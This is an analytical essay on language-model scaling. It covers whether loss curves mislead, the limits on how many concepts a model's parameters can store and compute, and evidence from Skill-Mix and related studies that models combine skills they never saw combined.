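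### Could the shape of the curve be misleading?

Toby Ord, a philosopher who has been critical of the returns to scaling, worries that the curve's shape may be an artefact of how OpenAI measured it. Mowshowitz doubts this but concedes it is possible, and notes that OpenAI tested on only a small amount of text.

One possible cause is a change of tokenizer. GPT-4o introduced one with a larger vocabulary, and it isn't clear whether OpenAI corrected for this. Suppose the old tokenizer splits a piece of code into 300 tokens and the loss is 0.91 per token, for a total of 273. If the new tokenizer needs only 285 tokens, a model that predicts the code equally well has the same total loss but a loss of 0.96 per token. It would appear to have lost more than half of the improvement from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4. These token counts are made up, but any reduction in tokens would raise the loss per token in the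 same way. An uncorrected change would therefore hide some progress after GPT-4, and the loss might have fallen slowly in the years when it looks flat.

Dividing by bytes instead of tokens removes this problem:

$$\text{bits per byte} = \frac{\text{loss per token} \times \text{number of tokens}}{\text{number of bytes} \times \ln 2}$$

Both models in the example score 0.39. Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft AI, has suggested that developers with different tokenizers report this figure. Microsoft didn't need it to compare MAI-2 Base with the base model of GPT-5.6 Sol, because MAI-2 Base uses OpenAI's tokenizer. The comparison shows that another company's model can reach a similar loss on the code, but it isn't evidence about the flat years.

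The mix of training text could have a larger effect. A developer who adds more program code will usually get a lower loss on code, even if the model becomes no better at anything else. Pachocki calls loss on code a poor measure of GPT-2 and GPT-3 because of the text they were trained on. Later models have a milder form of the same problem if the share or quality of code in their training text changed from one to the next. Newer models may also have been trained on more recent programming libraries, which would help them predict a recent codebase. Du and colleagues found that models with equal loss had about equal ability when their training text was the same, but OpenAI's models span years in which developers changed their training text a great deal.

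The test is small, but all the models predicted the same code, so an unusually easy snapshot would lower every loss. A bigger problem is that a small sample from one company covers few kinds of text. A model could learn how OpenAI's programmers like to name their variables and improve its loss without becoming a better programmer. Good prediction also isn't the same as being right, as researchers at Google DeepMind have pointed out, according to PYMNTS. For example, a model that predicted real code perfectly would have to predict its bugs too.

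None of these explanations easily fits the whole curve. The tokenizer change would make later models look worse, so it can't explain why they look so much better in 2026. More code in the training text could explain a sudden fall, but not the mathematical results that came with it. OpenAI could rule out the code explanation by publishing the same series for ordinary prose.

### Are small gains worth more near the floor?

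Pachocki expects progress on loss to slow as models approach the entropy floor, but he expects smaller reductions in loss to bring larger leaps in intelligence. He gives no derivation. One way to make the idea precise is to assume that ability depends on the share of the excess loss (the loss above the floor) that a model has removed. The table shows that share for three falls in OpenAI's loss, for several assumed levels of the floor.

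| Assumed floor | From 0.99 to 0.91 | From 0.91 to 0.76 | From 0.76 to 0.69 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8% | 16% | 9% |
| 0.30 | 12% | 25% | 15% |
| 0.50 | 16% | 37% | 27% |
| 0.65 | 24% | 58% | 64% |

The first and last falls in loss are almost the same size. If the floor is zero, they remove almost the same share of the remaining loss. If the floor is 0.65, the first removes a quarter of the loss above it and the last removes nearly two thirds. So Pachocki could be right, but only if models are already close to the floor, which is unknown.

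There is another reason, unrelated to proportions, to expect late gains to be more valuable. Most tokens in a program are easy to predict, such as closing brackets and repeated names. Suppose that predicting one token in a thousand requires understanding what the program is for, and that a model gives the correct token a probability of 1 percent. If the model learns to predict that token with certainty, its loss on the token falls from 4.6 to 0, but its average loss falls by only 0.0046. As models master the easy tokens, more of the remaining improvement has to come from hard ones like this. However, some of that improvement may also come from learning many trivial habits of particular programmers, and the average loss doesn't show which kind of learning reduced it.

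The first version of the argument also does not imply faster progress. If the excess loss follows a power law in compute, removing a given share of it takes the same multiple of compute each time. With a floor of 0.65 and the compute exponent from Hoffmann and colleagues' fit, reducing the loss from 0.99 to 0.91 would take about 6 times the compute, and reducing it from 0.76 to 0.69 would take more than 700 times. Near the floor, a small reduction in loss would add more ability but also require more compute, and the two effects would cancel. Each further step in ability would still require multiplying the compute by the same factor, unless better methods reduced the amount needed.

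The historical record is inconclusive. The mathematical results at a loss of 0.76 look like a large gain in ability for a modest fall in loss. But Mowshowitz asks how much of the connection between loss and ability is causal, since almost everything about the models was improving at the same time. OpenAI also changed its post-training between GPT-4 and the model that solved the problems, so the lower loss can't account for all of the gain.

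### Does making models larger still pay?

The pessimistic reading of scaling laws starts from their exponents. In the 2020 fit by Kaplan and colleagues, loss fell with compute as C^−0.050, so halving the loss takes 2²⁰, or about a million, times as much compute. This increase is easy to miss on the usual logarithmic plots. On this reading, the achievement of the past few years was mainly that companies found the money to increase compute so enormously.

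The calculation is sound, but customers don't pay for lower loss. Reducing loss by a few percent might be worth very little, or it might separate a model that can solve open problems from one that can't. Returns in ability or money can be good even when returns in loss are poor, and the case for further spending rests on ability and money. The exponents do show that progress by scaling alone requires budgets to keep growing by large factors, which can't go on indefinitely.

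Sara Hooker, who runs the start-up Adaption Labs, goes further in a February 2026 interview with The Indian Express, *Making models bigger won't get us far, AI must adapt like humans*. She says that scaling laws are broken and that making transformers bigger will bring no more gains. She thinks reinforcement learning and extra computation when a model answers give much more for the money. Progress up to GPT-5.2 supports this last point.

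Hooker's claim that larger models have nothing more to offer has held up less well. OpenAI's base models began to improve quickly in the same year, and the company says investment in compute is one of the main reasons. She also argued more narrowly that, even if pretraining still brings gains, nobody will quadruple the size of their model in the next year. She could be right, since OpenAI doesn't say how large its models are or whether it has changed their architecture.

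In *Expensive new evidence that scaling is not all you need* (March 2026), Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longtime AI critic, argues that scaling has failed twice more. He points to a disappointing model from Meta and to Elon Musk's admission that xAI "was not built right first time around". This is weak evidence about scaling laws, since Marcus doesn't compare the training loss of either company's models with a prediction, and an expensive model can disappoint because of poor data, bad engineering or bad management. The two cases do count against the cruder belief that spending enough money guarantees a leading model.

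Raschka thinks OpenAI's chart confirms what he had been saying for a year, that pretraining had not levelled off but had become boring compared with reinforcement learning. He is right that the loss is still falling, but a curve plotted against time can keep falling while each step becomes far more expensive, so his observation doesn't answer the objection about returns. Transformer's *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough* found little hard evidence in July 2026 that scaling was about to stop working. The doubts it reports from the AI researchers Yann LeCun and Ilya Sutskever are mostly about whether scaling is enough to reach human-level intelligence or beyond.

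Pachocki expects the biggest change to come from AI systems that improve pretraining methods. He has seen a model suddenly start solving open problems in mathematics, and he thinks a similar run of discoveries in deep learning is conceivable as soon as 2027. Better models would find ways to lower the loss, and the lower loss would give still better models, so progress would compound in the strict sense. This compounding would occur in the research process, not in the network's concepts, so it could happen even if learning one concept did not make the next one easier to learn. So far, OpenAI attributes only a smaller part of the acceleration in 2026 to automation, although it says AI has contributed meaningfully to the design of its most recent models.

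## How many concepts can a model of a given size store and use?

The number of unrelated concepts a model can use grows at most roughly in proportion to its parameter count, because each concept needs parameters that specify when it applies and what follows from it. The number of nearly perpendicular directions in a layer is a much looser limit, since it can grow exponentially with the layer's width. Combinations of concepts can outnumber the parameters if the network handles them by general rules instead of giving each one its own parameters.

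### Room for directions

The overlap between two directions is the cosine of the angle between them, so it is 0 for perpendicular directions. For two random directions in *m* dimensions, the probability that the overlap is larger than ε, whether positive or negative, is at most 2e^(−mε²/2). Among F random directions there are about F²/2 pairs, so on average at most F²e^(−mε²/2) pairs overlap by more than ε. When that number is below 1, there must be some set of F directions without any such pair. A layer therefore has room for at least about

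$$F = e^{\,m\varepsilon^2/4}$$

directions. Researchers usually cite the Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma, a mathematical result from 1984, for this kind of argument. The table applies the formula to M2's width of 3,072 and to a layer twice as wide.

| Largest overlap allowed | Smallest angle | Directions at width 3,072 | Directions at width 6,144 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 84° | 2,200 | 4.7 million |
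| 0.15 | 81° | 32 million | 10¹⁵ |
| 0.20 | 78° | 22 trillion | 5 × 10²⁶ |
| 0.30 | 73° | 10³⁰ | 10⁶⁰ |

The first entry is lower than 3,072, the number of directions that can be exactly perpendicular, so the formula is useful only at somewhat larger overlaps. Doubling the width squares the number in every row. If every direction could carry a concept, the number of concepts would grow exponentially with width, not just the number of their combinations.

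A direction is only useful, though, if the network can read the feature back from it, which depends on how many features are active at once. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, a survey by Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), gives a small example in which two features share one dimension. One feature adds 1 and the other subtracts 1. A ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, can recover each feature perfectly unless both are active and cancel out. If each is independently active 1 percent of the time, this happens on one input in 10,000, and the readings capture 99 percent of the variation in each feature. If each is active half the time, the readings are no better than always guessing the average.

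With many directions, interference from the active features adds up. If up to *k* features are active, each at a strength of 1, and no reading may be off by more than a half, then no overlap may exceed 1/(2*k*). At M2's width, the formula guarantees room for 7 × 10²⁰ features if two are active at once, 1.8 billion if three are, and 160,000 if four are. With five active, it guarantees room for fewer features than there are dimensions.

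Arranging the features more cleverly wouldn't help much. According to Shi and colleagues, *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* proves that if one linear readout has to work for every possible set of *k* active features, the width must grow almost as fast as *k*², but only logarithmically with the total number of features. Methods that search for the smallest set of features that explains the activations need a width roughly proportional to *k*, but a single layer has no obvious way to run such a search.

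These guarantees are for the worst case. Overlaps usually have mixed signs and partly cancel, so 100 active features with random directions typically cause an interference of about 0.18 at width 3,072. Real networks can therefore probably have many more than four features active at once, as long as they can tolerate occasional errors. *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* proposes that this interference is the source of the power law.

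### How much the parameters can store

If M2 had 22 trillion features in one layer and stored each feature's direction separately, at 3,072 numbers per direction, it would need nearly 300,000 times as many parameters as it has. A network might generate some directions from others, but it can do this less when the concepts are unrelated. Two groups have measured how much unrelated information a network's parameters can hold.

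Allen-Zhu and Li invented up to 20 million people for *Physics of Language Models* (2024) and gave each a random birth date, birth city, university, major and employer. They turned these facts into short biographies with varied wording and trained models on nothing else. Because the facts are random, a model can't infer them, and we can calculate how much information they contain. A birth date drawn from 67,200 possibilities takes about 16 bits, and all the facts about one person take about 48 bits, plus a few for the name. They then used each model's performance to calculate the minimum number of bits it must have stored.

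Models of many sizes and shapes stored about 2 bits of knowledge per parameter. At that rate, a model with 100 million parameters can hold the details of about 4 million people. Allen-Zhu and Li stress that such models can also learn to answer questions about the people, so this is more than word-for-word recall. The number of bits per parameter depends on how often the model sees each fact during training and how precisely developers store the parameters afterwards.

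| Condition | Bits per parameter |
|---|---|
| Each fact seen 1,000 times | 2 |
| Each fact seen 100 times | 1 |
| Seen 1,000 times, parameters then rounded to 8 bits | 2 |
| Seen 1,000 times, parameters then rounded to 4 bits | 0.7 |

Useless text in the training data further lowers the amount of useful knowledge a model stores per parameter. When only one training token in eight was useful and each useful fact appeared 100 times, the models stored a twentieth as much useful knowledge as they did without the useless text. Putting a special token in front of the useful passages raised this to about half as much. A model trained on ordinary web pages may therefore store much less than 2 bits per parameter.

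Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, trained models on sequences of random tokens, which contain no patterns to learn. A random token from a vocabulary of 2,048 carries 11 bits. If a trained model gives the correct token a probability of one half, specifying the token takes only 1 more bit, so the model has stored the other 10. Morris and colleagues made the dataset larger until the total stored by a model stopped rising, at about 3.6 bits per parameter. Training with 32 bits per parameter instead of 16 raised the average stored per parameter only from 3.51 to 3.83 bits, so most of the extra precision went unused.

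The two experiments measure different things, which probably explains much of the gap between their results. Morris and colleagues count every bit by which the model improves its guesses, on data it only has to memorise. Allen-Zhu and Li count only the facts in their biographies, although the model must also learn how English sentences work and connect each name with facts whose order and wording vary. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) treats the two results as a range of 2 to 4 bits, and cites a 2024 study by Lu and colleagues which also found that the number of facts a model can store grows in proportion to its size.

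At 2 bits per parameter, M2 could hold about 460 billion bits. That is 0.02 bits for each of 22 trillion concepts, which is too little to record one yes-or-no fact about each. So the exponential number of directions can't correspond to an exponential number of unrelated concepts.

### One network out of many

The number of possible networks grows exponentially with the number of parameters, but the amount each network can store only doubles when the parameters double. If a network has N parameters and each can take 2^b values, there are 2^(bN) possible networks. With 8 bits per parameter, that is 2 to the power of 1.8 trillion for a network of M2's size. A trained model is only one of these networks. It takes bN bits to specify which one, and everything the model has learned has to fit into those bits.

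This ceiling applies to any possible way of storing information in the parameters. Current training doesn't come close to it. The models that Morris and colleagues trained at 16 bits per parameter stored only 3.5 bits of information per parameter. Better training might therefore increase capacity several times over, but it couldn't make capacity grow exponentially with the number of parameters.

### Computing with features

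A network has to store features and also compute new ones from them. Elhage and colleagues showed that a tiny network can do this computation in superposition, with several features sharing the same neurons. Hänni, Mendel and colleagues (2024), in *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition*, studied how far such sharing can go when a network has to compute the AND of every pair of features. Each AND is a new feature that is active only when both features in the pair are.

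The obvious way to compute the AND of every pair of features uses one neuron per pair, or 499,500 neurons for 1,000 features. Hänni and colleagues instead connect each neuron to a random selection of features and set its threshold so that it responds when at least two of them are active. To read the AND of a pair, they average the neurons connected to both features. Other active features sometimes trigger the same neurons, but averaging keeps the resulting error small when few features are active.

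The number of neurons then grows only roughly with the square root of the number of features, while the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of features. The proof ignores logarithmic factors, which Shi and colleagues calculate come to about 25 billion for a million features in an easier version of the task. The result therefore describes a trend for very large numbers and gives little information about networks of realistic size.

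Hänni and colleagues also proved that a sufficiently wide network with random parameters already contains the AND of every pair of concepts in a readable form. So being able to read a combination of concepts from a model's activations doesn't show that the model learned or uses that combination.

It is also unclear how often training finds solutions of this kind. Shi and colleagues describe a series of experiments with networks that had to apply a simple function to 100 features using 50 neurons. The first network, in 2025, did better than one that handles 50 features perfectly and ignores the rest. A later analysis found that this advantage came from an unintended mixing of the features in the task, and that it disappeared when the mixing was removed. When another team trained a network on squared error without the mixing, it ignored half the features. The network shared its neurons among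 all 100 features only when the team penalised large errors more heavily, and each feature then used 5 to 7 neurons.

### A lower bound on parameters

Adler and Shavit (2024), in *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition*, prove that sharing has a limit. They consider a network design that must be able to compute any list of F ANDs, with the parameters determining which list. Different lists need different parameters. Their theorem states that if there are T possible tasks, then for almost all of them the parameters must contain at least log₂ T bits. With *n* input features,

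$$T = \binom{\binom{n}{2}}{F}\,F! \qquad\Rightarrow\qquad \log_2 T \;\geq\; \log_2 F! \;\approx\; F\log_2 F$$

For a list of 10,000 ANDs on 1,000 features, this comes to about 189,000 bits, or 19 per AND. Some of those bits specify the order of the outputs. If any order will do, about 71,000 bits are enough, or 7 per AND. The bound still grows as F log F if the network may give wrong answers on a fixed share, below one half, of the relevant inputs.

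A layer of width *m* has about m² parameters. With a fixed number of layers and a fixed number of bits per parameter, a network can therefore compute at most about m²/log m features. Adler and Shavit also construct a network that comes close to this limit, so the true maximum for this task is near the bound.

The number of features a layer can represent grows exponentially with its width, but the number it can compute grows only roughly as the square of the width. This is because the activations only have to identify the few features active on the current input, while the parameters must contain the rule for every feature, including the inactive ones. Identifying one of 22 trillion features takes about 44 bits, so 440 bits are enough to identify ten.

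The theorem applies to arbitrary lists. Hänni and colleagues' network computes all pairs with far fewer neurons than the bound would require for an arbitrary list of that length. This doesn't contradict the theorem, because there is only one set of all pairs, so the parameters don't have to specify which pairs to include. Adler and Shavit conclude that the number of parameters is a good estimate of how many features a network computes. That is reasonable for concepts as unrelated as the entries in a random list, but a network could compute many more features if they follow a common rule. Their results also cover only features that are either on or off, and the network they construct must grow exponentially with the number of features active at once.

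### Counting features in real models

Researchers have tried to count the features in trained models directly, usually with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to rewrite a model's activations as a sum of a few directions from a long list. Adler and Shavit report that researchers used this method in 2024 to find about 12 million interpretable features in Claude 3 Sonnet, and thought the total was likely orders of magnitude higher.

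The count depends heavily on the method, because researchers choose the length of the autoencoder's feature list before training it. A single feature for dogs in a short list may split into separate features for dogs in stories, dog breeds and veterinary advice in a longer one, and neither length is obviously correct.

An autoencoder can list combinations as if they were basic features. Suppose a model has two independent features, A and B, each active on 10 percent of inputs. If the list has one entry for each feature, an average of 0.20 entries are active per input. If it instead has entries for "A only", "B only" and "both", the average is 0.19. Autoencoders are trained to use few entries at a time, so training may produce the three entries instead of the two. A researcher who then counts combinations of entries will count some combinations twice.

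A good test score doesn't establish which features are real. Shi and colleagues describe a 2026 experiment with autoencoders whose directions barely moved from their random starting points. On several common tests, these scored almost as well as fully trained ones. We therefore can't yet use extraction studies to determine how the number of features grows with model size. An autoencoder may find more features in a larger model only because researchers set it to learn more.

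Kaplan and colleagues found that a network's shape has little effect on its loss, which raises a further puzzle about how features fit into layers. Suppose two models have the same number of parameters and the same training text, but the second has layers twice as wide. The number of parameters is proportional to the number of layers times the square of their width, so the second model has a quarter as many layers. If both models learn the same features and divide them evenly among their layers, each layer of the second holds four times as many features in twice as many dimensions. This should cause more interference, unless the features are active less often. But how often a concept comes up depends on the text, which is the same for both models. So the second model should have a noticeably higher loss, contrary to Kaplan and colleagues' finding.

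At least one of the assumptions must be wrong. The two models may have learned different features, since networks can solve even simple arithmetic tasks in more than one way. The layers may be so far from full that the extra crowding hardly matters. Or the layers may repeatedly correct the same estimate, as in Liu's theory, rather than dividing up the features. A wider and shallower model would then have less interference but make fewer corrections. Without knowing which explanation is right, we can't multiply the features in one layer by the number of layers to get the model's total.

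### Which part of the counting claim survives

Limits on storage and computation rule out exponential growth in the number of unrelated concepts, but the counting claim doesn't depend on it. Growth in proportion to the parameters is more than enough, and measurements of stored facts make that plausible. However, those measurements show only what larger models can store, and if Liu is right, larger models gain hardly any new concepts.

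Even where the claim holds, a model can't learn most combinations one by one. A million concepts form about 500 billion pairs. Storing one arbitrary yes-or-no fact about each pair would take about 500 billion bits, slightly more than M2's estimated capacity. There are about 80 billion times as many sets of four as pairs. For almost all of these combinations, the model has to work out its response from what it knows about the parts. If the parts interact in ways that no general rule covers, it will get many of them wrong, however many combinations its activations can represent.

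## Do language models become able to combine skills they never saw combined?

Language models probably do become able to combine skills they never saw combined, although combining skills lowers accuracy, and the number of skills a model can handle at once seems to grow much more slowly than the model. In 2023, GPT-4 combined six randomly chosen skills in short texts more often than its training text can easily explain. Arora and Goyal had already argued that scaling laws imply such an ability. Under their assumptions, making both the model and its training text ten times larger roughly doubles the number of skills it can reliably combine, so the number of combinations it can produce grows enormously.

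### From loss to skills

Arora and Goyal start with a list of skills and a huge collection of text passages. They link each passage to the *k* skills a reader needs to understand it and call the resulting network the skill graph. They assume these *k* skills are a random draw from the list.

To measure understanding, they imagine multiple-choice questions inserted into the passages, such as "Who feared violence?" after Winograd's sentence about the councilmen. Their key assumption is that a model's average loss on these questions closely tracks its excess loss on ordinary text. A model fails a passage if its losses on that passage's questions add up to at least one half, which can happen if it gives substantial probability to a wrong answer on just one question. If the average loss per passage is 0.05, the model can fail at most 10 percent of the passages, because more failures would push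 the average above 0.05.

Competence on a skill is the model's success rate on passages that need it. A failure counts against every skill the passage needs, even if only one caused the mistake. This measure is strict, but it means the theory doesn't have to define what combining skills involves.

The failures might all fall on the same few skills. A model that fails 10 percent of passages could, for example, fail every passage that needs irony. The main theorem limits how often this can happen. Let θ be the share of failed passages. Then at least a share 1 − α of the skills have a failure rate of at most βθ, provided that

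$$\theta\log\frac{1}{\theta}+(1-\theta)\log\frac{1}{1-\theta} \;<\; k\theta\left(\alpha\beta\log\beta+(1-\alpha\beta)\log\frac{1-\alpha\beta}{1-\alpha}\right)$$

The left side measures the number of ways to choose which passages fail. The right side measures how unlikely it is that a given choice hits a group of skills β times as often as chance would. If the right side is larger, no choice of failures can produce such a concentration. The table shows what the theorem guarantees when a model fails 10 percent of passages.

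| Skills per passage | Highest failure rate for at least 80 percent of skills |
|---|---|
| 4 | 40% |
| 8 | 31% |
| 16 | 24% |

If the failures were spread evenly, every skill would have a failure rate of 10 percent. The guarantee is much weaker, but it holds however the failures are distributed. It also improves as passages require more skills, so Arora and Goyal predict that models learn skills more effectively from complex text than from simple text at the same loss.

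### From single skills to sets of eight

If a larger model has half the excess loss of a smaller one, it has the same guarantee on pairs of skills that the smaller one had on single skills. We can show this by joining the passages two at a time. Each joined passage has the same total excess loss for the larger model as a single passage had for the smaller one. It needs 2*k* random skills, which we can treat as *k* random pairs, so the calculation for pairs is identical to the earlier one for single skills. With a quarter of the excess loss, the guarantee extends to sets of four.

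This resembles the *pᵏ* calculation from earlier sections. If a model that gets single skills right 90 percent of the time halves its errors, it gets them right 95 percent of the time. If the errors are independent, it should then get pairs of skills right about 90 percent of the time, since 0.95² is 0.9025. The theorem shows that a similar result holds even if the errors are not independent.

Under the Chinchilla formula, increasing both parameters and data tenfold halves the excess loss. The table starts with a model competent at 10,000 single skills.

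| Increase in parameters and in data | Increase in compute | Skills combined at once | Possible combinations of that size |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 1 | 10,000 |
| 10 times | 100 times | 2 | 50 million |
| 100 times | 10,000 times | 4 | 416 trillion |
| 1,000 times | 1 million times | 8 | 2.5 × 10²⁷ |

As compute increases, the number of skill combinations a model can handle grows very quickly, but the number of skills it can combine at once only doubles with each hundredfold increase. These trends support different forecasts, one about how wide a variety of unfamiliar requests a model can handle and the other about how complicated a single request can be. For a job that needs 32 skills at once, the starting model would have to be 100,000 times larger and train on 100,000 times as much text.

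The rate depends on the scaling law. In the corrected fit by Besiroglu and colleagues, the same tenfold increase removes 56 percent of Chinchilla's excess loss. The number of skills would multiply by about 2.3 with each tenfold increase and reach about 12 after a thousandfold increase. Increasing only the parameters helps much less. For Chinchilla, ten times the parameters would remove about a fifth of the excess loss, enough for only 1.2 times as many skills.

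These figures are guaranteed minimums, so real models could do better. But the guarantee covers only sets of up to *k* skills, where *k* is the number an ordinary passage needs. Scaling alone can't extend the guarantee to sets of 32 skills if ordinary passages need only ten.

### How safe are the assumptions?

The most doubtful assumption is that text mixes skills at random. Legal reasoning often appears with formal language and seldom with nursery rhymes. Arora and Goyal partly allow for this by dividing text into clusters, such as news, science and program code, and assuming random mixing only within each cluster. The theory then gives no guarantee for a pair of skills that never appear together in any cluster. It also can't predict how quickly the loss falls in each cluster, so the average loss could fall while the model barely improves in one of them.

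Even within a cluster, a model could fail on a fifth of all sets of four and still satisfy the guarantee. The sets it fails on might be those least like anything in its training text. But the remaining four fifths are still far too many for a model to have memorised.

How closely loss tracks understanding is also uncertain. Arora and Goyal prove that wherever the excess loss is ε, there is some question that the model gets wrong with probability at most √(2ε). But the question is artificial, since it asks which of two lists contains the next word. If errors on realistic questions fell only as the square root of the excess loss, each tenfold increase in parameters and data would multiply the number of skills a model can combine by about 1.4 instead of 2. Combining eight skills would then take a millionfold increase.

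A bigger limitation is that the theory assumes much of what we want it to explain. If passages mix skills at random, most new passages contain combinations that the training text lacked, so a model with low loss on new passages must already handle many new combinations. Arora and Goyal show that scaling laws imply this ability, but they don't explain how a network acquires it.

### A model with a threshold

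*An Information Theory of Compute-Optimal Size Scaling, Emergence, and Plateaus* (Nayak and Varshney, 2024) proposes a related theory in which the ability to combine skills appears suddenly. In this theory, a network first learns concepts from text and then builds skills from those concepts. It can learn a concept from a passage only if it already knows every other concept there. For example, it can learn concept A from a passage about A alone, and then learn B from a passage about A and B. Learning stops when every remaining passage has either no unknown concepts or at least two.

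Some error-correcting codes recover lost symbols in the same way, so Nayak and Varshney could use existing results from coding theory. They assumed that the number of concepts a model can hold is proportional to its parameters, and derived the rule that parameters and data should grow in equal proportion. Learning gets stuck early if there is too little text, and if there is too much, the developer could have used the compute to train a larger model that could hold more concepts.

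Two skills are linked if they occur together often enough in the training text. Nayak and Varshney then assume that combining skills is transitive, so a model that has seen A with B and B with C can also combine A with C. It can therefore combine any skills connected by a chain of links. If the skills have fewer than one link each on average, they form many small groups. Above one link, a single large group appears. Its share of all skills, γ, satisfies

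$$\gamma = 1-e^{-c\gamma}$$

where *c* is the average number of links per skill. A task that needs *m* skills succeeds with probability of at least about γ^m.

| Average links per skill | Skills in the largest group | Success on tasks that need four skills |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0% | 0% |
| 1.1 | 18% | 0.1% |
| 1.5 | 58% | 12% |
| 2.0 | 80% | 40% |
| 3.0 | 94% | 78% |

With 1,000 skills, an average of two links per skill requires only 1,000 linked pairs, or 0.2 percent of all pairs. The model could then combine about 63 percent of all pairs. This compounding would come entirely from transitivity, which Nayak and Varshney assume without testing. The assumption is strong because two skills in the largest group would typically be around ten links apart. A model that has seen metaphor with sarcasm, and sarcasm with legal argument, may not have learned how to use a metaphor in a legal argument.

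The theory also arranges skills in levels, where advanced skills require basic ones. If a task needs skills from several widely separated levels, the score rises in steps with plateaus between them. A plateau may therefore precede another rise, although on a real benchmark it might also be permanent. Nayak and Varshney chose the settings for their illustration and did not fit them to real models.

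### Testing real models

For Skill-Mix, Yu and colleagues chose 101 skills that have a Wikipedia entry or listing, including metaphor, red herring and modus ponens (the inference from "if P then Q" and "P" to "Q"). They left out skills that appear in almost any text, because a model could use those by accident. They also chose 100 fairly rare topics, such as sewing and beekeeping. Each question lists *k* random skills and a topic, with a definition and an example of each skill, and the model must write a text of at most *k* − 1 sentences.

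For one question, GPT-4 had to write a text about duelling that showed self-serving bias, metaphor, everyday physics and a statistical syllogism, which applies a general tendency to a particular case. It wrote as a duellist who called the fight "this dance with steel" and said his victory was as certain as an object's fall. The duellist reasoned that he must be nimble because most renowned duellists are, and said that only uneven ground could defeat him. The text was one sentence too long, but GPT-4 fixed this when asked to check it. Yu and colleagues took more than seven minutes on average to answer such questions themselves.

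A text gets a point for each skill it uses, and one each for staying on topic, making sense and keeping to the length limit. The table shows how often models got every point in the strictest version, graded by GPT-4. This version excludes the 17 most common skills and gives no credit for a skill that the text names.

| Model | 2 skills | 3 skills | 4 skills | 5 skills | 6 skills |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
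| LLaMA-2, 7 billion parameters | 3% | 0% | 0% | | |
| LLaMA-2, 13 billion | 6% | 0% | 0% | | |
| LLaMA-2, 70 billion | 22% | 0% | 0% | | |
| GPT-3.5 | 40% | 4% | 0% | 0% | |
| GPT-4 | 95% | 66% | 48% | 12% | 8% |

Each model had three attempts at every combination, and only the best counted. If the attempts were independent, GPT-4's 12 percent success rate on combinations of five skills would mean it succeeded on about 4 percent of individual attempts.

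The results suggest that combining skills adds difficulty of its own. With two skills, GPT-4's texts earned 98 percent of the points for skills. At that rate, its texts for five skills should have shown all five about 90 percent of the time, but only 12 percent got full marks. Most of the failures were near misses, since the five-skill texts earned 79 percent of the skill points on average.

The LLaMA-2 models offer a rough check on the doubling rule because they differ in size but were trained on the same text. Under the original, more lenient rules, Yu and colleagues judged that scores dropped off at two skills for the smallest model and at three for the other two. The Chinchilla formula predicts that going from 7 to 70 billion parameters lowers excess loss by 30 percent, and so raises the number of skills about 1.4 times. A rise from two to three is consistent with that but too coarse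 to confirm the rule. Size isn't the only factor, since Falcon, with 180 billion parameters, did no better than the largest LLaMA-2.

### Had GPT-4 seen the combinations before?

Yu and colleagues estimated how often a given combination of *k* skills and a topic should occur in training text:

$$\text{expected occurrences} = p_s^{\,k}\;p_t\;L$$

Here *p_s* is the average probability that a passage shows a given skill, *p_t* is the same for a topic, and *L* is the number of sentences in the training text. They had GPT-4 look for skills and topics in thousands of random passages from RedPajama, a public collection of 1.2 trillion tokens. Their upper estimates were 1.44 percent for *p_s*, 0.22 percent for *p_t*, and 50 billion for *L*.

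| Skills | Expected occurrences of each combination | GPT-4's success rate |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4.7 | 48% |
| 5 | 0.07 | 12% |
| 6 | 0.001 | 8% |

GPT-4's training text could have contained every combination of four skills several times. With five skills, at most about 7 percent of the combinations would appear in that text, so at least two fifths of GPT-4's successes must have involved new combinations. With six, almost all of them must have.

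The result for five skills is uncertain because OpenAI hasn't disclosed how much text it used to train GPT-4. *Can Models Learn Skill Composition from Examples?* repeats the estimate for 2 trillion tokens and finds that 11 percent of the combinations would appear in the text, just below GPT-4's score. With 10 trillion tokens, the share would exceed 50 percent. The result for six skills is much more certain. By the same formula, it would take about 100 trillion tokens for 8 percent of the combinations to appear, more than three times what MiniMax used for M2.

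The formula also assumes that skills occur independently, which Yu and colleagues checked only for pairs. Some of the skills are clearly related. *Learning Composable Chains-of-Thought* (2025), which reuses part of Skill-Mix, notes that the logical and rhetorical skills overlap heavily. Suppose the presence of other skills doubles the probability of each further one. The expected number of occurrences for six skills then rises to 0.03, still below GPT-4's success rate. If it triples the probability, the number rises to 0.24, and the argument fails. (This is somewhat unfair to GPT-4, because related skills would make the same few combinations occur again and again, and the formula counts every repeat.)

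There were also few successes. Yu and colleagues tested 100 combinations of each size. If they simply dropped those containing a common skill, about 39 combinations of five skills and 32 of six would remain, so the reported scores would represent about five and three successes. Five successes out of 39 can't reliably distinguish a true rate of 12 percent from one of 7 percent. But even one success with six skills would be surprising if GPT-4 could only repeat combinations it had seen in text, and only one in a thousand combinations appeared there.

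GPT-4 probably produced new combinations of skills, but they may have been shallow. Skill-Mix allows a model to put a metaphor in one sentence and a syllogism in the next, whereas many real tasks require one skill to change how another is used.

### Teaching small models to combine

In *Can Models Learn Skill Composition from Examples?*, Zhao and colleagues fine-tuned two small models on 13,957 texts written by GPT-4, each showing one, two or three skills. The texts that combined skills used only literary and rhetorical ones. The 48 held-out skills, from areas such as logic, physical knowledge and reasoning about other minds, appeared only one at a time. The table shows how often the models got full marks on the held-out skills.

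| Model | Fine-tuning texts | 1 skill | 2 skills | 3 skills | 4 skills | 5 skills |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-2, 13 billion | None | 46% | 28% | 4% | 1% | 0% |
| | Single skills | 87% | 43% | 5% | 1% | 0% |
| | Up to three skills | 96% | 78% | 37% | 9% | 2% |
| Mistral, 7 billion | None | 85% | 48% | 8% | 1% | 1% |
| | Single skills | 97% | 64% | 20% | 5% | 4% |
| | Up to three skills | 97% | 86% | 49% | 26% | 13% |

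Training on single skills nearly doubled LLaMA-2's success with one skill but hardly helped it combine three. If the model had applied three skills independently, each at its single-skill success rate of 87 percent, it would have succeeded 66 percent of the time instead of 5. Combining skills therefore seems to be partly a separate ability, and training on some combinations improves others. Part of this ability may just be fitting several skills into very few sentences, which any of the combined texts could teach.

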